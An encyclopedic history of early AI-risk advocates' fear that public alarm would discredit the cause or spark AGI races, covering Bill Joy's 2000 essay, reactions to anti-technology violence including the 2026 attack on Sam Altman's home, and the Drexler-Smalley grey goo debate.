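# Early fears that public alarm about AI would cause a backlash or speed up AGI races

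## What the early AI risk community feared from publicity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Between 2000 and 2014, a small circle of researchers, writers and donors argued that AGI might one day cause a global catastrophe. Most of them followed a research-first strategy, which put technical and strategic research, and talks with selected experts, ahead of any public campaign. They did not campaign for regulation or a halt. One of their several reasons was a fear that widespread public alarm about AI would leave the world less safe than silence would.

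### The organizations and their means

The oldest organization in the circle was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded on 27 July 2000. The "singularity" was the point at which self-improving machines would far surpass human intelligence, and the Institute kept the name until 2013, when it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated mission until 2006 was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI with goals designed to be good for humanity. An organization that intends to build AGI itself has an obvious reason not to call for a ban on it, whatever it thinks about publicity.

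The Institute was also poor. A LessWrong contributor who reviewed its tax filings in *SIAI* (2011) found that it ended 2004 with about $32,000. In 2007 three donors, including PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, gave it a total of $323,000. In 2009 it lost about $119,000 to theft. It did not avoid the press, though. From 2006 to 2012 it ran an annual public conference, the Singularity Summit, which *TIME* and the *Guardian* covered.

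The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. In an insider's history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that, besides the director, the early staff consisted of three salaried researchers, who sometimes worked on less relevant topics because those brought in funding. FHI's first big subject was the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a main research topic only around 2010 and 2011, after one chapter of Bostrom's planned book on existential risk became unmanageable. That chapter grew into *Superintelligence* (2014).

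LessWrong is a community blog about how to reason well. Yudkowsky started it in early 2009 from his posts on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that he and the economist Robin Hanson had written since November 2006. At its peak it had more than 15,000 page views a day, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*. The Singularity Institute recruited there, and FHI had helped to launch Overcoming Bias. So the same few people turn up in all three places, and when several of them voice the same worry about publicity, that is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may have picked it up from one another.

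Funding for AI safety stayed tiny to the end of the period. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts the combined spending of FHI and MIRI in 2014, when they did nearly all the work in the field, at $1.75 million. The US National Science Foundation's division for intelligent systems alone had about $176 million in 2013, a hundred times as much, according to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*. By 2025, technical AI safety alone had about 620 full-time-equivalent researchers, according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025).

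### What a campaign would have looked like

Most AI researchers of the time either thought AGI was remote or didn't think about it. Programs could play chess or spot fraud, but each did one kind of task, and nobody knew how to build a machine that could learn any job. Researchers also remembered the field's failed forecasts, which went back to the Dartmouth conference of 1956. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposed responses to the danger, lists Gordon Moore, Douglas Hofstadter and Steven Pinker among those who expected AGI only in the distant future. Some critics objected to the discussion itself. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called worry about AGI an "imprudent pastime" because it drew attention away from nearer threats.

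In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues conceded that nobody could be very confident that human-level AI would arrive within a few decades. They argued only that nobody could rule it out, and that the stakes justified preparing.

A campaigner in 2005, for example, could therefore not have pointed to a product or an accident. Some writers did propose restrictions. The legal scholar Richard Posner wanted a US federal board with power to forbid research that posed an undue risk to human survival. Grant Wilson later outlined a treaty that would require states to regulate AGI research, or suspend it for a time, once a body of experts agreed that there was reason for concern. Anthony Berglas proposed outlawing more powerful processors and destroying existing ones, though he has since given up on the idea. Campaigning for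 any of these would have meant asking legislators to restrict a thriving industry because of a machine that most experts did not expect to see.

Waiting to warn the public was also risky. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Ben Goertzel, who was himself trying to build AGI, and a co-author suggested that regulation might need an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that makes the possibility of AGI obvious to everyone. But full AGI might follow soon afterward, while arms control treaties take years to negotiate. The problem is worst under a hard takeoff, in which AI goes very quickly from roughly human level to far beyond it. On this view, a campaign would not persuade anyone until it was too late to help.

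### Harm and futility

That last worry is an infeasibility argument, that a campaign could not succeed because AI development cannot be stopped. The backfire argument is the separate claim that campaigning about AI risk would leave the world less safe than staying silent.

If a group had petitioned Washington in 2005 to ban AGI research, officials might have filed the petition and forgotten it, or Congress might have passed a ban that laboratories evaded. In either case the group would have wasted its time and left the world roughly as it was. But if someone at the Pentagon had read the petition, noticed that apparently serious people thought AGI would decide wars, and started a crash programme to build it, sending the petition would have been worse than doing nothing.

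Roughly, let *p* be the chance that a campaign wins restrictions that work, *B* the benefit if it does, and *H* the expected harm from campaigning. Ignoring the effort involved, the campaign is worth *pB* − *H*. The infeasibility argument is that *p* is close to zero, and the backfire argument is that *H* is larger than *pB*. Neither implies the other. A hopeless petition might do no harm, or even some good if it brought able researchers into the field. But the two arguments support each other, because when *p* is very small, even a little harm can outweigh the expected benefit. This is probably one reason why people so often made both arguments together.

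Much of what the early community wrote against restrictions is about *p*. Yudkowsky and colleagues mention the computer scientist Bill Joy, whose 2000 essay called for relinquishment, or deliberately giving up certain dangerous technologies. They answer that the benefits and competitive advantages of AI would make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce. Sotala and Yampolskiy also reject relinquishment, because nobody has ever permanently given up a comparably general technology. Neither objection is a reason to think that Joy did harm by asking, and the backfire argument depends on that more specific claim.

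### Five feared outcomes

One fear was that publicity would discredit the subject. People who knew thinking machines mainly from films would associate the warning with robot rebellions, Luddism or extremism, and AI researchers and funders would then avoid the subject to protect their reputations. *SIAI* quotes Yudkowsky's half-joking scale of "shock levels" for futurist ideas, on which an idea one level beyond what listeners are used to produces enthusiasm, while one four levels beyond "can get you burned at the stake". The community's close ties to transhumanism, the movement for using technology to go beyond human limits, probably added to the problem. But the contributor who quoted the scale saw a benefit in publicity. They expected favourable coverage of the Singularity Summit to make the ideas less shocking, which would make it easier for experts who feared social condemnation to join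 in.

The early AI risk community feared that publicity would politicize the issue. If one party or movement took up the cause, its opponents would reject it for that reason. People would then base their views on AI risk on loyalty instead of evidence, and one side would oppose even modest safety measures.

One fear was that an alarmed public would demand action and legislators would respond with hastily written, unworkable rules. Nobody could say where ordinary AI ended and dangerous AGI began, and Goertzel and his co-author noted that attempts to draw the line had failed. Rules might therefore burden harmless software and miss the dangerous projects. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that interest groups would lobby over the text, and that developers who thought the fears overblown would follow only the letter of the law.

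One fear was that restrictions in one place would move the research to people or countries that care less about safety. The sociologist James Hughes argued that outlawing a technology only sends it abroad. On its own, this argument implies only that a ban would be ineffective, since the danger stays the same if the work moves to an equally careful country. To conclude that a ban would increase the danger, one must also assume that the careful people are the ones who obey it.

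One fear was that publicity would make AGI strategically attractive. To justify drastic measures, campaigners would have to explain how powerful AGI would be. States and companies would then notice the power, discount the danger, and race to build it first, cutting corners on safety. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite several writers for a related worry, that limits on AGI research in one country might give others an incentive to speed up. The economist James Miller imagined a worse outcome, in which a country that believed it was losing the race launched a nuclear first strike.

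People who feared an AGI race did not always give the same advice. Sotala and Yampolskiy, one of whom worked at MIRI, knew the argument that limits could provoke rivals. They were still "generally supportive of regulation" because they counted an AGI arms race among the worst possible scenarios and thought regulation might prevent one. The disagreement was about whether regulation would make a race more or less likely, and there was little evidence to settle it before anyone had tried regulation.

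### Fears that pull against each other

Some of the five outcomes would make others less likely. A cause that ministers and generals dismiss as fringe is unlikely to start an arms race. Unworkable rules and most kinds of displacement could happen only if the campaign first had some success, which a discredited campaign would not have.

A person could still fear all of these outcomes without contradiction. The public might laugh while a few well-placed officials or entrepreneurs take an interest. Ridicule might come first and belief ten years later. The audience might also accept only half of the message. AGI can attract people for strategic reasons if they believe it is powerful, even if they don't believe it is dangerous, so a campaign that failed completely as a warning could still draw people to AGI. Someone who doesn't know how the public will react can reasonably put some weight on each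 bad result, but nobody can reasonably treat them all as likely at the same time with the same audience.

Later readers also risk treating every possible reaction to a warning as confirmation of these fears, which would make the theory of little use. They could take public indifference as a sign of discredit, and government action as a sign of unworkable rules or a race.

### What would count as evidence

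So it matters to ask separately whether someone held a given fear, whether it changed what they did, and whether it came true.

The best evidence that the early AI risk community feared publicity is a statement from the time in which a named person says that publicity or campaigning would cause a particular harm. Recollections from years later are weaker evidence because by then people know what happened. A remark that treaties are hard to enforce isn't evidence of this fear, since someone could believe that and still think a campaign would be harmless.

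Showing that the fear changed behaviour is harder, because there were many other reasons to stay quiet. The Singularity Institute had little money and at first wanted to build AGI itself, FHI had grants to fulfil, and many people thought research was the best use of additional money. Better evidence would be a case in which somebody had the means and the occasion to campaign, declined, and gave the expected harm as the reason. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* comes fairly close, attributing the shortage of focused outreach largely to organizations "stepping carefully" to avoid messages that might frame the issue badly. But this is one observer's judgement, and it dates from 2017, when more money was available. The same article credits FHI and MIRI with significant outreach work, so the caution it describes was about how to speak in public.

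An AI race would vindicate the people who kept quiet to prevent one only if public warnings helped cause it. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* directly accuses people who spread the belief in superintelligent AI of inspiring the founding of OpenAI and other leading laboratories. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* attributes the race among AI companies to a more commercial trigger, the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Both could be right, since OpenAI made ChatGPT. In that case, whether the fear came true depends on whether OpenAI, or a company much like it, would have been founded without the warnings.

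## Bill Joy's 2000 essay and the association with anti-technology radicals

An early test of these fears came in April 2000, a few months before the Singularity Institute was founded. Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published a long essay in *Wired*, a magazine that had spent most of a decade promoting digital technology. *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) asked scientists to stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. Joy introduced the danger with a passage by a man whose bombs had killed three people, so his call for a halt was especially likely to look like extremism.

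### From self-replication to relinquishment

Joy was an unlikely author for the essay. He had developed the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and helped to design three microprocessors, and he had never felt that he was building anything intelligent. In a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil tell the philosopher John Searle that people were going to become robots or fuse with them. Joy had thought of sentient robots as science fiction. He had also expected chips to reach physical limits around 2010, but colleagues persuaded him that electronics built from single molecules could sustain progress for another 30 years. He estimated that by 2030 machines might be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and that an intelligent robot would then be possible.

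Joy's argument covers genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics, which he called GNR. All three could produce things that copy themselves, so one mistake may turn into many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Joy feared a designed plague, "grey goo" (tiny replicators that consume the biosphere) and a robot species that outcompetes humanity. He thought the robots were the most distant of the three, but that once one intelligent robot existed, a robot species would be only a small step away.

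Joy then argued that a small group or even one person might use the new technologies to kill on a huge scale, because they would mostly require knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials, guarded information and large installations. Governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and Joy remarked that nobody makes money by publicizing the dangers.

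Joy drew a historical parallel with the physicists who built the atomic bomb. They began because they feared that Hitler would get one first, and they carried on after Germany had surrendered. They went ahead with the first test even though they had once worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere, a risk that a revised calculation put at three in a million. After the war, Robert Oppenheimer and others proposed that nations hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The resulting plan reached the United Nations in 1946 and failed, and the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in 1949. Joy concluded that scientists must set limits before a breakthrough, because afterwards the work has a momentum that nobody has the courage to stop.

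Joy also feared an arms race over GNR, which he called perhaps the greatest risk of all because races are so hard to end. But he expected it to grow out of habit, profit and competition if people failed to agree on what to give up. People who later made the backfire argument worried that a call for restraint might itself start the race. Joy did not share that worry, and it doesn't seem to have occurred to him that a general might read his essay as a list of technologies to acquire.

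Joy considered two alternatives to relinquishment and rejected both. He thought colonizing space would leave most people behind, and the colonists might take the problem with them. Defensive shields, such as the nanotechnological immune system that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed, could attack the biosphere they were supposed to protect. Joy instead proposed relinquishing dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". As a precedent, he cited the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, which treaties on biological and chemical weapons later built on.

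The precedent is weaker than Joy needed, because a country can give up biological weapons without giving up microbiology, whereas GNR research, as he pointed out, doesn't divide neatly into military and civilian parts. He therefore wanted inspections like those for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, covering company laboratories and cyberspace, with new kinds of intellectual property protection so that firms would accept them. Scientists would swear something like a Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. He didn't specify which research would have to stop, or who would decide. His only immediate request was for a larger public discussion, and he had already suggested that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take up the subject.

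### The Kaczynski passage

Kurzweil had given Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which contained several paragraphs headed "The New Luddite Challenge". The passage starts from the assumption that machines can do everything better than people. People might then let the machines make more and more decisions, until society depends on them so heavily that switching them off would be suicide. Or a small elite might keep control of the machines and have no use for everybody else. A ruthless elite could exterminate the masses, while a kind one could keep them contented, with the status of domestic animals.

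Readers of Kurzweil's book learn only on turning the page that the passage is by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who had attacked scientists and others over 17 years. Joy's essay also delays naming him, so readers judge the reasoning before they know whose it is. Joy had already tried this on friends, handing them the book and watching their faces when they found out who had written the passage.

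Joy was careful about what he endorsed. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane. One of the bombs had gravely injured his friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. But he wrote that calling Kaczynski a Luddite did not answer his argument, and he saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". He then quoted Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist who was not hostile to technology, and who expected superior robots to drive people to extinction much as North American mammals had displaced South America's marsupials. Later, after describing his own career, Joy wrote that he trusted it was clear he was not a Luddite.

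Joy's argument does not depend on Kaczynski. He could have made the same case about robots using Moravec alone, and his points about self-replication and the atomic scientists draw on neither man. By citing Kaczynski, Joy accepted a risk to his reputation in order to be honest about where his unease had started, and perhaps also for the effect on the reader.

### Replies and smears

In March 2000, when the April issue was already out, The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* reported that "sensationalists", or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had seized on the Kaczynski extract, although the essay was about the risks of future technology. The article named no one, so it is second-hand evidence of how much hostile coverage there was. The Register called the essay a landmark and well worth reading. It doubted that a robotic world was possible in its readers' lifetimes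 and that the inspections Joy proposed were practical.

*Tidings of Joy (NOT)* (2000), written for designers and manufacturers and published the following winter on James Woudhuysen's website, is a direct example of the association. It makes much of Joy's long quotation from the Unabomber, acknowledges Joy's disgust at the bombings, and compares the robots he feared to "molecular Josef Mengeles". It also makes ordinary objections, for example that Joy ignored the labour and money needed to turn a laboratory result into a product, at a time when even conventional chip factories were about to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. An introduction added many years later calls Joy's reference to the Unabomber "friendly", which is unfair to what he wrote. It also complains that Joy's views have since become completely mainstream, which, if true, would mean the smear failed.

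The more serious replies ignored Kaczynski or treated him as irrelevant. John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and the Berkeley researcher Paul Duguid answered within weeks. *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) called Joy "no luddite" but argued that he had tunnel vision, seeing the technology coming but not the society around it. In the 1950s futurists had promised a small nuclear plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties then drastically slowed nuclear power. Genetically modified crops had also looked unstoppable until about a year before, when boycotts and protests put their makers on the defensive. Brown and Duguid complained that futurologists like to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were easy. They thought worries about robots were premature because computer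 science was about as far as ever from a machine with the common sense of a five-year-old, which was a fair description in 2000 but no longer is.

Brown and Duguid wrote against Joy, but their examples count against the infeasibility argument. If campaigners and regulators could stall nuclear power and frighten seed companies, then public pressure can hold back some technologies. Brown and Duguid even suggested that Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells had helped to prevent the disasters they foretold, because society acted on the warning. They ended by thanking Joy for saying that there could be trouble ahead.

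Brown and Duguid were less comfortable a year later, when they published a longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They repeated that Joy was "clearly no Luddite", but allowed that Luddites might have jumped on his bandwagon. They understood why he had to shout, since few people had heard of nanotechnology and most had heard only good things about computers. But they feared the debate might be "unintentionally disarming" society by spreading a sense of inescapable gloom. In this backfire argument, the audience believes the warning so completely that it gives up, whereas in the five fears that later circulated in the AI risk community, it laughs at the warning or joins a race. Brown and Duguid offered no evidence that anyone had reacted this way.

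Max More, a philosopher at the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist think tank, was much angrier. His reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), calls relinquishment both unworkable and "ethically appalling". He thought it unworkable because six billion people would never agree to give up such large medical, economic and military benefits, and because states had failed to contain even nuclear weapons, which are comparatively easy to detect. His ethical objection was that it would deny treatment to billions of people who would suffer and die without it. He also argued that relinquishment would only ever be partial, so it would disarm responsible people and leave the most powerful tools to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He therefore concluded that open societies should speed up.

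More also accused Joy of scaring a public that was already unreasonably afraid of new technologies. He worried that this would slow progress, which anyone who wanted a slowdown would have welcomed. His concern differed from the early AI risk community's fear of publicity, though the two sound similar.

Kurzweil, whose conversation with Joy had prompted Joy's essay, published a rebuttal, *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), in October. He agreed with Joy about the dangers and reported that he often defended him against commentators who thought the technologies impossible, but he disagreed about how much to give up. Kaczynski wanted to renounce all technology, and Joy's proposal covered broad fields. Kurzweil would rule out only particular designs, such as nanomachines able to copy themselves in a natural environment, which Drexler's Foresight Institute had already proposed to forbid. He called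 this "fine-grained" relinquishment and wanted it alongside regulatory oversight and technical defences. He argued that abandoning whole fields would drive them underground and give terrorists a monopoly on deadly expertise.

Kurzweil also quoted Kaczynski in his rebuttal. He first presented, without naming its author, the argument that nobody can keep the good parts of modern technology and discard the bad. He then revealed that Kaczynski had written it and said he was right about how entangled the benefits and risks are. Joy had used Kaczynski to show that the danger was real, while Kurzweil used him to show that a broad halt would sacrifice too many benefits.

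By the end of 2000, More and Kurzweil had both stated the displacement fear about partial relinquishment, a policy they thought would do harm if governments adopted it. Neither claimed that Joy had made the world more dangerous by publishing his essay.

### Respectable danger, abandoned remedy

On this evidence, the Kaczynski quotation brought Joy some bad press but did little to discredit his subject. *Tidings of Joy (NOT)* records that Howard Gardner, a prominent education scholar, called the piece courageous, and More, though scornful, also credited Joy with courage. The sample is skewed, though, because most of these writers were technologists or futurists with their own reasons to take a famous colleague seriously. Their replies are little evidence of how ordinary newspaper readers reacted to a computer scientist who partly agreed with the Unabomber.

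Kurzweil wrote that Joy's warnings were not entirely new, but that people listened because he was one of the country's leading technologists, just as they did when the financier George Soros criticized capitalism. If Kurzweil was right, the response to the essay is poor evidence of what would have happened to a less eminent campaigner. The Singularity Institute was small and new, and could not have counted on the same tolerance.

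Joy got serious people to discuss the danger, but nearly all of those who replied to him opposed relinquishment, his proposed remedy. No state gave up genetics, nanotechnology or robotics. Nanotechnology's leaders tried to distance their field from the grey goo scare, and the AI risk writers who discussed relinquishment, including Yudkowsky, mainly did so to reject it. Joy denied being a Luddite, but the charge persisted, and a think tank later gave AI "alarmists" a mock award for Luddism.

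### Bombs in Mexico and a rule on LessWrong

The association with violence returned in 2011, when a Mexican group calling itself Individuals Tending Towards Savagery sent a series of explosive parcels to universities. On 8 August, one parcel injured two researchers at the Monterrey Institute of Technology's Mexico City campus, one of them severely. The group mainly denounced nanotechnology, but also artificial intelligence. Physics Today's *Unabomber copycat bomb injures Mexican scientists* relayed a report in the *Chronicle of Higher Education* that Kaczynski had inspired the group.

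A year later Phillips (2012) reported on the aftermath for *Nature* in *Armed resistance* and found that some Mexican researchers blamed more moderate critics for stoking the fear. They meant the ETC Group, a small Canadian nonprofit that had written about grey goo and wanted a moratorium on nanotechnology research. One biotechnologist, whose laboratory had been attacked by arsonists, did not hold ETC responsible but worried that extremists would use its views to justify themselves. Silvia Ribeiro, ETC's Latin America director, condemned the bombings and said they were helping nanotechnology by reducing the debate to a choice between nanotech and the bomb. Enrolment figures suggest that the bombings had at least not hurt the field, since the number of students in Mexican nanotechnology programmes rose from 500 to 800 between 2011 and 2012. The attackers also targeted a more moderate group,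 sending a device to Greenpeace Mexico.

LessWrong users noticed the story immediately. In the thread *Terrorists target AI researchers*, a pseudonymous commenter warned the others in capital letters to think for five minutes before writing anything interesting under their usual names. Another explained that praise for AI research might attract the bombers' attention, and that frank discussion of whether the bombers had a point might leave the Singularity Institute associated with "even marginal, theoretical support of terrorist activity". The bombers in fact regarded the Institute as an enemy. One of their texts, which a commenter found and translated, names the Institute as an ally of its donor Peter Thiel in a scheme to replace the natural world with a digital one.

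Still, the worry had some basis. A commenter pointed out that the Institute's whole mission rested on the belief that anyone who built AGI without first making it friendly would destroy the world, and asked what you do if you really believe that about someone's research. Critics of nanotechnology who talked about toxic particles did not face that question so starkly. Anyone who warns that a few laboratories may kill everybody has to expect it, including from journalists.

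In December 2012 Yudkowsky tried to remove talk of violence from LessWrong. A rule set out in *New censorship against hypothetical violence* let moderators delete any post or comment that advocated or "asked about" violence against identifiable real people or groups. He gave three reasons: such talk makes violence more likely, it makes LessWrong look bad, and plenty of other message boards have similar rules without harm. He extended the rule to other serious crimes because, he argued, discussing a crime in public is foolish whether or not the crime is a good idea. A user had recently published a post of the kind he meant and withdrawn it after criticism.

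Commenters in the thread that followed were unusually frank about reputation. In one reply defending the rule, Yudkowsky, evidently the writer, complains that people keep inventing the story that the Institute's ideas should encourage violence against AI researchers, though nobody there had raised it even as a hypothetical. With a rule in place, the Institute could cite it in response.

Many readers objected to the rule. Some thought its wording was far too broad, since it could cover talk of war, revolution, abortion or corporal punishment. Others said that self-policing had already worked, or that a special rule would make outsiders think LessWrong had a particular problem. One commenter argued that an open refutation is more convincing than a deletion, just as a blogger suspected of anti-Semitism does better to answer a vile comment than to delete it. A student who had planned to give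 the Institute about $100 was reconsidering.

The sharpest complaint came from several people who found it disturbing that the defenders relied so heavily on bad publicity as a reason, as if violence would be fine if nobody talked about it. They had a point about the emphasis, although Yudkowsky's first reason was about preventing harm. The defenders could have given a better answer by pointing to Mexico, where the attacks had maimed people without slowing the research. One commenter did tell the others that attacking AI researchers would not work, for half a dozen obvious reasons, and that saying so was a better reply than deletion.

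The rule is about the best evidence from the period that fear of discredit changed behaviour, because a named leader wrote down the motive at the time and the rule limited what people could publish. But it applied only to talk about violence. Members could still have called for a treaty or a ban on AGI research, so the rule doesn't explain why so few of them did.

### Threats and attacks in 2025 and 2026

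By the mid-2020s there were organized protest groups that an association with anti-technology radicals could hurt. PauseAI, founded in 2023, campaigns by lawful means for a halt to the most advanced AI. Stop AI, whose founders had left PauseAI because they wanted to use civil disobedience, protested at OpenAI's offices. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that a Stop AI cofounder was threatening to kill people there. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), the cofounder had disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of the group's leaders in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence.

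On 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), federal officials said he was carrying a document that described a plan to kill Altman and referred to humanity's "impending extinction" by AI. At a court appearance in July, a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing and new details emerged about the man's mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

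Other incidents that spring fit the pattern less well. Someone fired shots at Altman's home within three days of the firebombing, but the authorities attributed only the firebombing to hatred of AI, according to *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Days earlier, someone had shot at the house of an Indianapolis council member who backed a data centre, and left a note against data centres. Princeton researchers counted at least six cases in a year in which local officials were threatened or harassed over AI policy or data centres. Residents usually oppose data centres because of power bills and noise, and their opposition has little to do with warnings about AGI.

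Within two days of the firebombing, people were blaming it on warnings about AI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers" should look hard at what they had "helped incite". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalize young and anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. San Francisco's district attorney criticized incendiary rhetoric about AI in general, and Altman asked everyone to tone down the debate.

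The safety groups condemned the attack at once. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reported that the head of the Future of Life Institute, which funds PauseAI, did so the same day. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) said that the suspect had joined the group's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, one of which moderators had flagged as ambiguous. It said he had never held a role or attended an event. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, also said the field was not to blame. But he conceded that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, and said that preventing this takes continuous work.

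The accusation had more evidence behind it in 2026 than in 2000. Joy had only quoted a murderer, and the Mexican bombers had considered the Singularity Institute an enemy. But the man charged in 2026 had, if the federal complaint is accurate, adopted the safety movement's central claim about extinction and spent time on its forums. This does not show that campaigners caused the attack. AI executives, including Altman, have also said publicly that the technology could end in mass destruction, so a frightened young man could have found the idea without any protest group.

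It is harder to tell whether the firebombing damaged the movement. The loudest accusers were a technology investor in government and a long-standing critic, who would have disliked the campaigners anyway. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's separate American organization, spent the week of a planned demonstration at the Capitol answering questions about a man she had never worked with. This was a real setback, though perhaps a brief one. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping people who want to regulate technology together with people who want to destroy it, and argued that ignoring the first group can feed resentment.

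PauseAI reversed the backfire argument, arguing that without an organized, peaceful movement, desperate individuals would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. That is plausible, but the suspect had found two such movements and neither had kept him involved. According to Stop AI, he joined its forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and was told firmly that it would. He stopped posting there several months before the attack.

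## How nanotechnology's leaders reacted to the grey goo scare

Joy took the idea of grey goo from Drexler, who had described it in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. By the time Joy's essay made it famous, nanotechnology researchers had hundreds of millions of dollars a year in government money to protect. Over the next four years, a Nobel laureate declared Drexler's machines impossible, and Congress dropped a planned study of them. If the scare caused these reactions, this is a close precedent for what people feared would happen with AI, that those who warn about a technology end up discredited. But there was also a serious scientific case against Drexler.

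### Assemblers and grey goo

Chemists usually mix huge numbers of molecules and let them collide at random. Drexler proposed a device, the molecular assembler, that would carry a reactive molecule to an exact spot on a growing structure so that it bonded only there. He thought that if a computer directed many such steps, assemblers could build almost anything with atomic precision and no pollution.

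One assembler is far too small to make anything a person could use, so in the early designs it would build copies of itself, which would build more copies. If each machine copied itself once an hour, a single machine would become about 17 million in a day. In the grey goo scenario, the copying never stops and the machines consume every living thing.

In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) recalled fearing that the public would be so taken with benefits such as a cure for cancer that they would ignore the dangers, so he had also described a worst case. He was not asking for a halt, since he thought assemblers were inevitable and that their potential for abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies imperative.

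### Smalley's fingers

By 2000 scientists were using the word "nanotechnology" for almost any work at very small scales, including work on the particles in sunscreens. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme, that January, about two months before Joy's essay appeared. The annual budget request rose from $464 million for 2001 to $849 million for 2004, nearly all of it for work that had little to do with assemblers.

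Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996, had been a leading advocate of such a programme. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he argued that assemblers could not work. He said a machine would have to hold every atom involved in a reaction to control it, and its fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reports that Smalley also believed talk of the dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. Drexler quoted him as saying that "we should not let this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream scare us away from nanotechnology" and that the federal initiative should go forward.

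Drexler answered with an open letter in the spring of 2003, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed that December with three more letters. He called the fingers a straw man because he wanted to position whole molecules, whose atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours without being held. Enzymes and ribosomes in living cells already do precise chemistry without fingers.

Smalley accepted the example of enzymes but used it to argue against Drexler. He said that enzymes work in water, so they cannot build anything that is unstable in water, and that no living thing makes steel or a crystal of silicon. An assembler that worked without water, he argued, would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries. Drexler replied that conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, and that keeping them apart until then would prevent most unwanted reactions.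 Smalley agreed that a robot arm could push two molecules into reacting, but said it would usually be the wrong reaction. He thought very few reactions would work reliably. Neither man cited an experiment that settled the question.

Smalley ended by describing a talk he had given to about 700 school students in the Houston area, who had written essays on why they were "nanogeeks". He read the 30 best and found that nearly half assumed self-replicating nanobots were possible, and that most were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Drexler had already said that Smalley's attempt to calm the public with false claims of impossibility would fail and would expose other researchers to a "destructive backlash".

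### The hearing of April 2003

Grey goo reached a wider audience in November 2002 through *Prey*, Michael Crichton's novel about swarms of predatory nanorobots. Early in 2003 the ETC Group, the nonprofit that some Mexican researchers later accused of stoking fear, called for a moratorium, largely because tiny particles might be toxic. That spring British newspapers reported that Prince Charles feared grey goo, though he later wrote that he had never used the phrase.

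The US House of Representatives was then considering a bill to put the federal programme into law. On 9 April its science committee held a hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology, transcribed in *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (House Committee on Science, 2003). The chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, did not share the fear of grey goo but worried that the debate itself might turn into grey goo. In a submitted statement, Representative Nick Smith accused unnamed groups of spreading fear to raise money and complained that some wanted a complete moratorium. He thought such tactics had already delayed safe genetically modified crops.

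Vicki Colvin, a chemist who directed a federally funded nanotechnology centre at Smalley's university, warned that fear could bring the industry "to its knees" even if the dangers never materialized. She thought nanorobots were a distraction, but she told the committee that nobody knew whether the nanoscale particles in sunscreen were harmful. She asked it to spend 5 per cent of the research budget on social, ethical and environmental effects, up from a share she guessed was below 1 per cent. Colvin had much the same worries as Smalley, yet she wanted more public discussion of risk, because she believed makers of genetically modified crops had lost public trust by sharing too little information.

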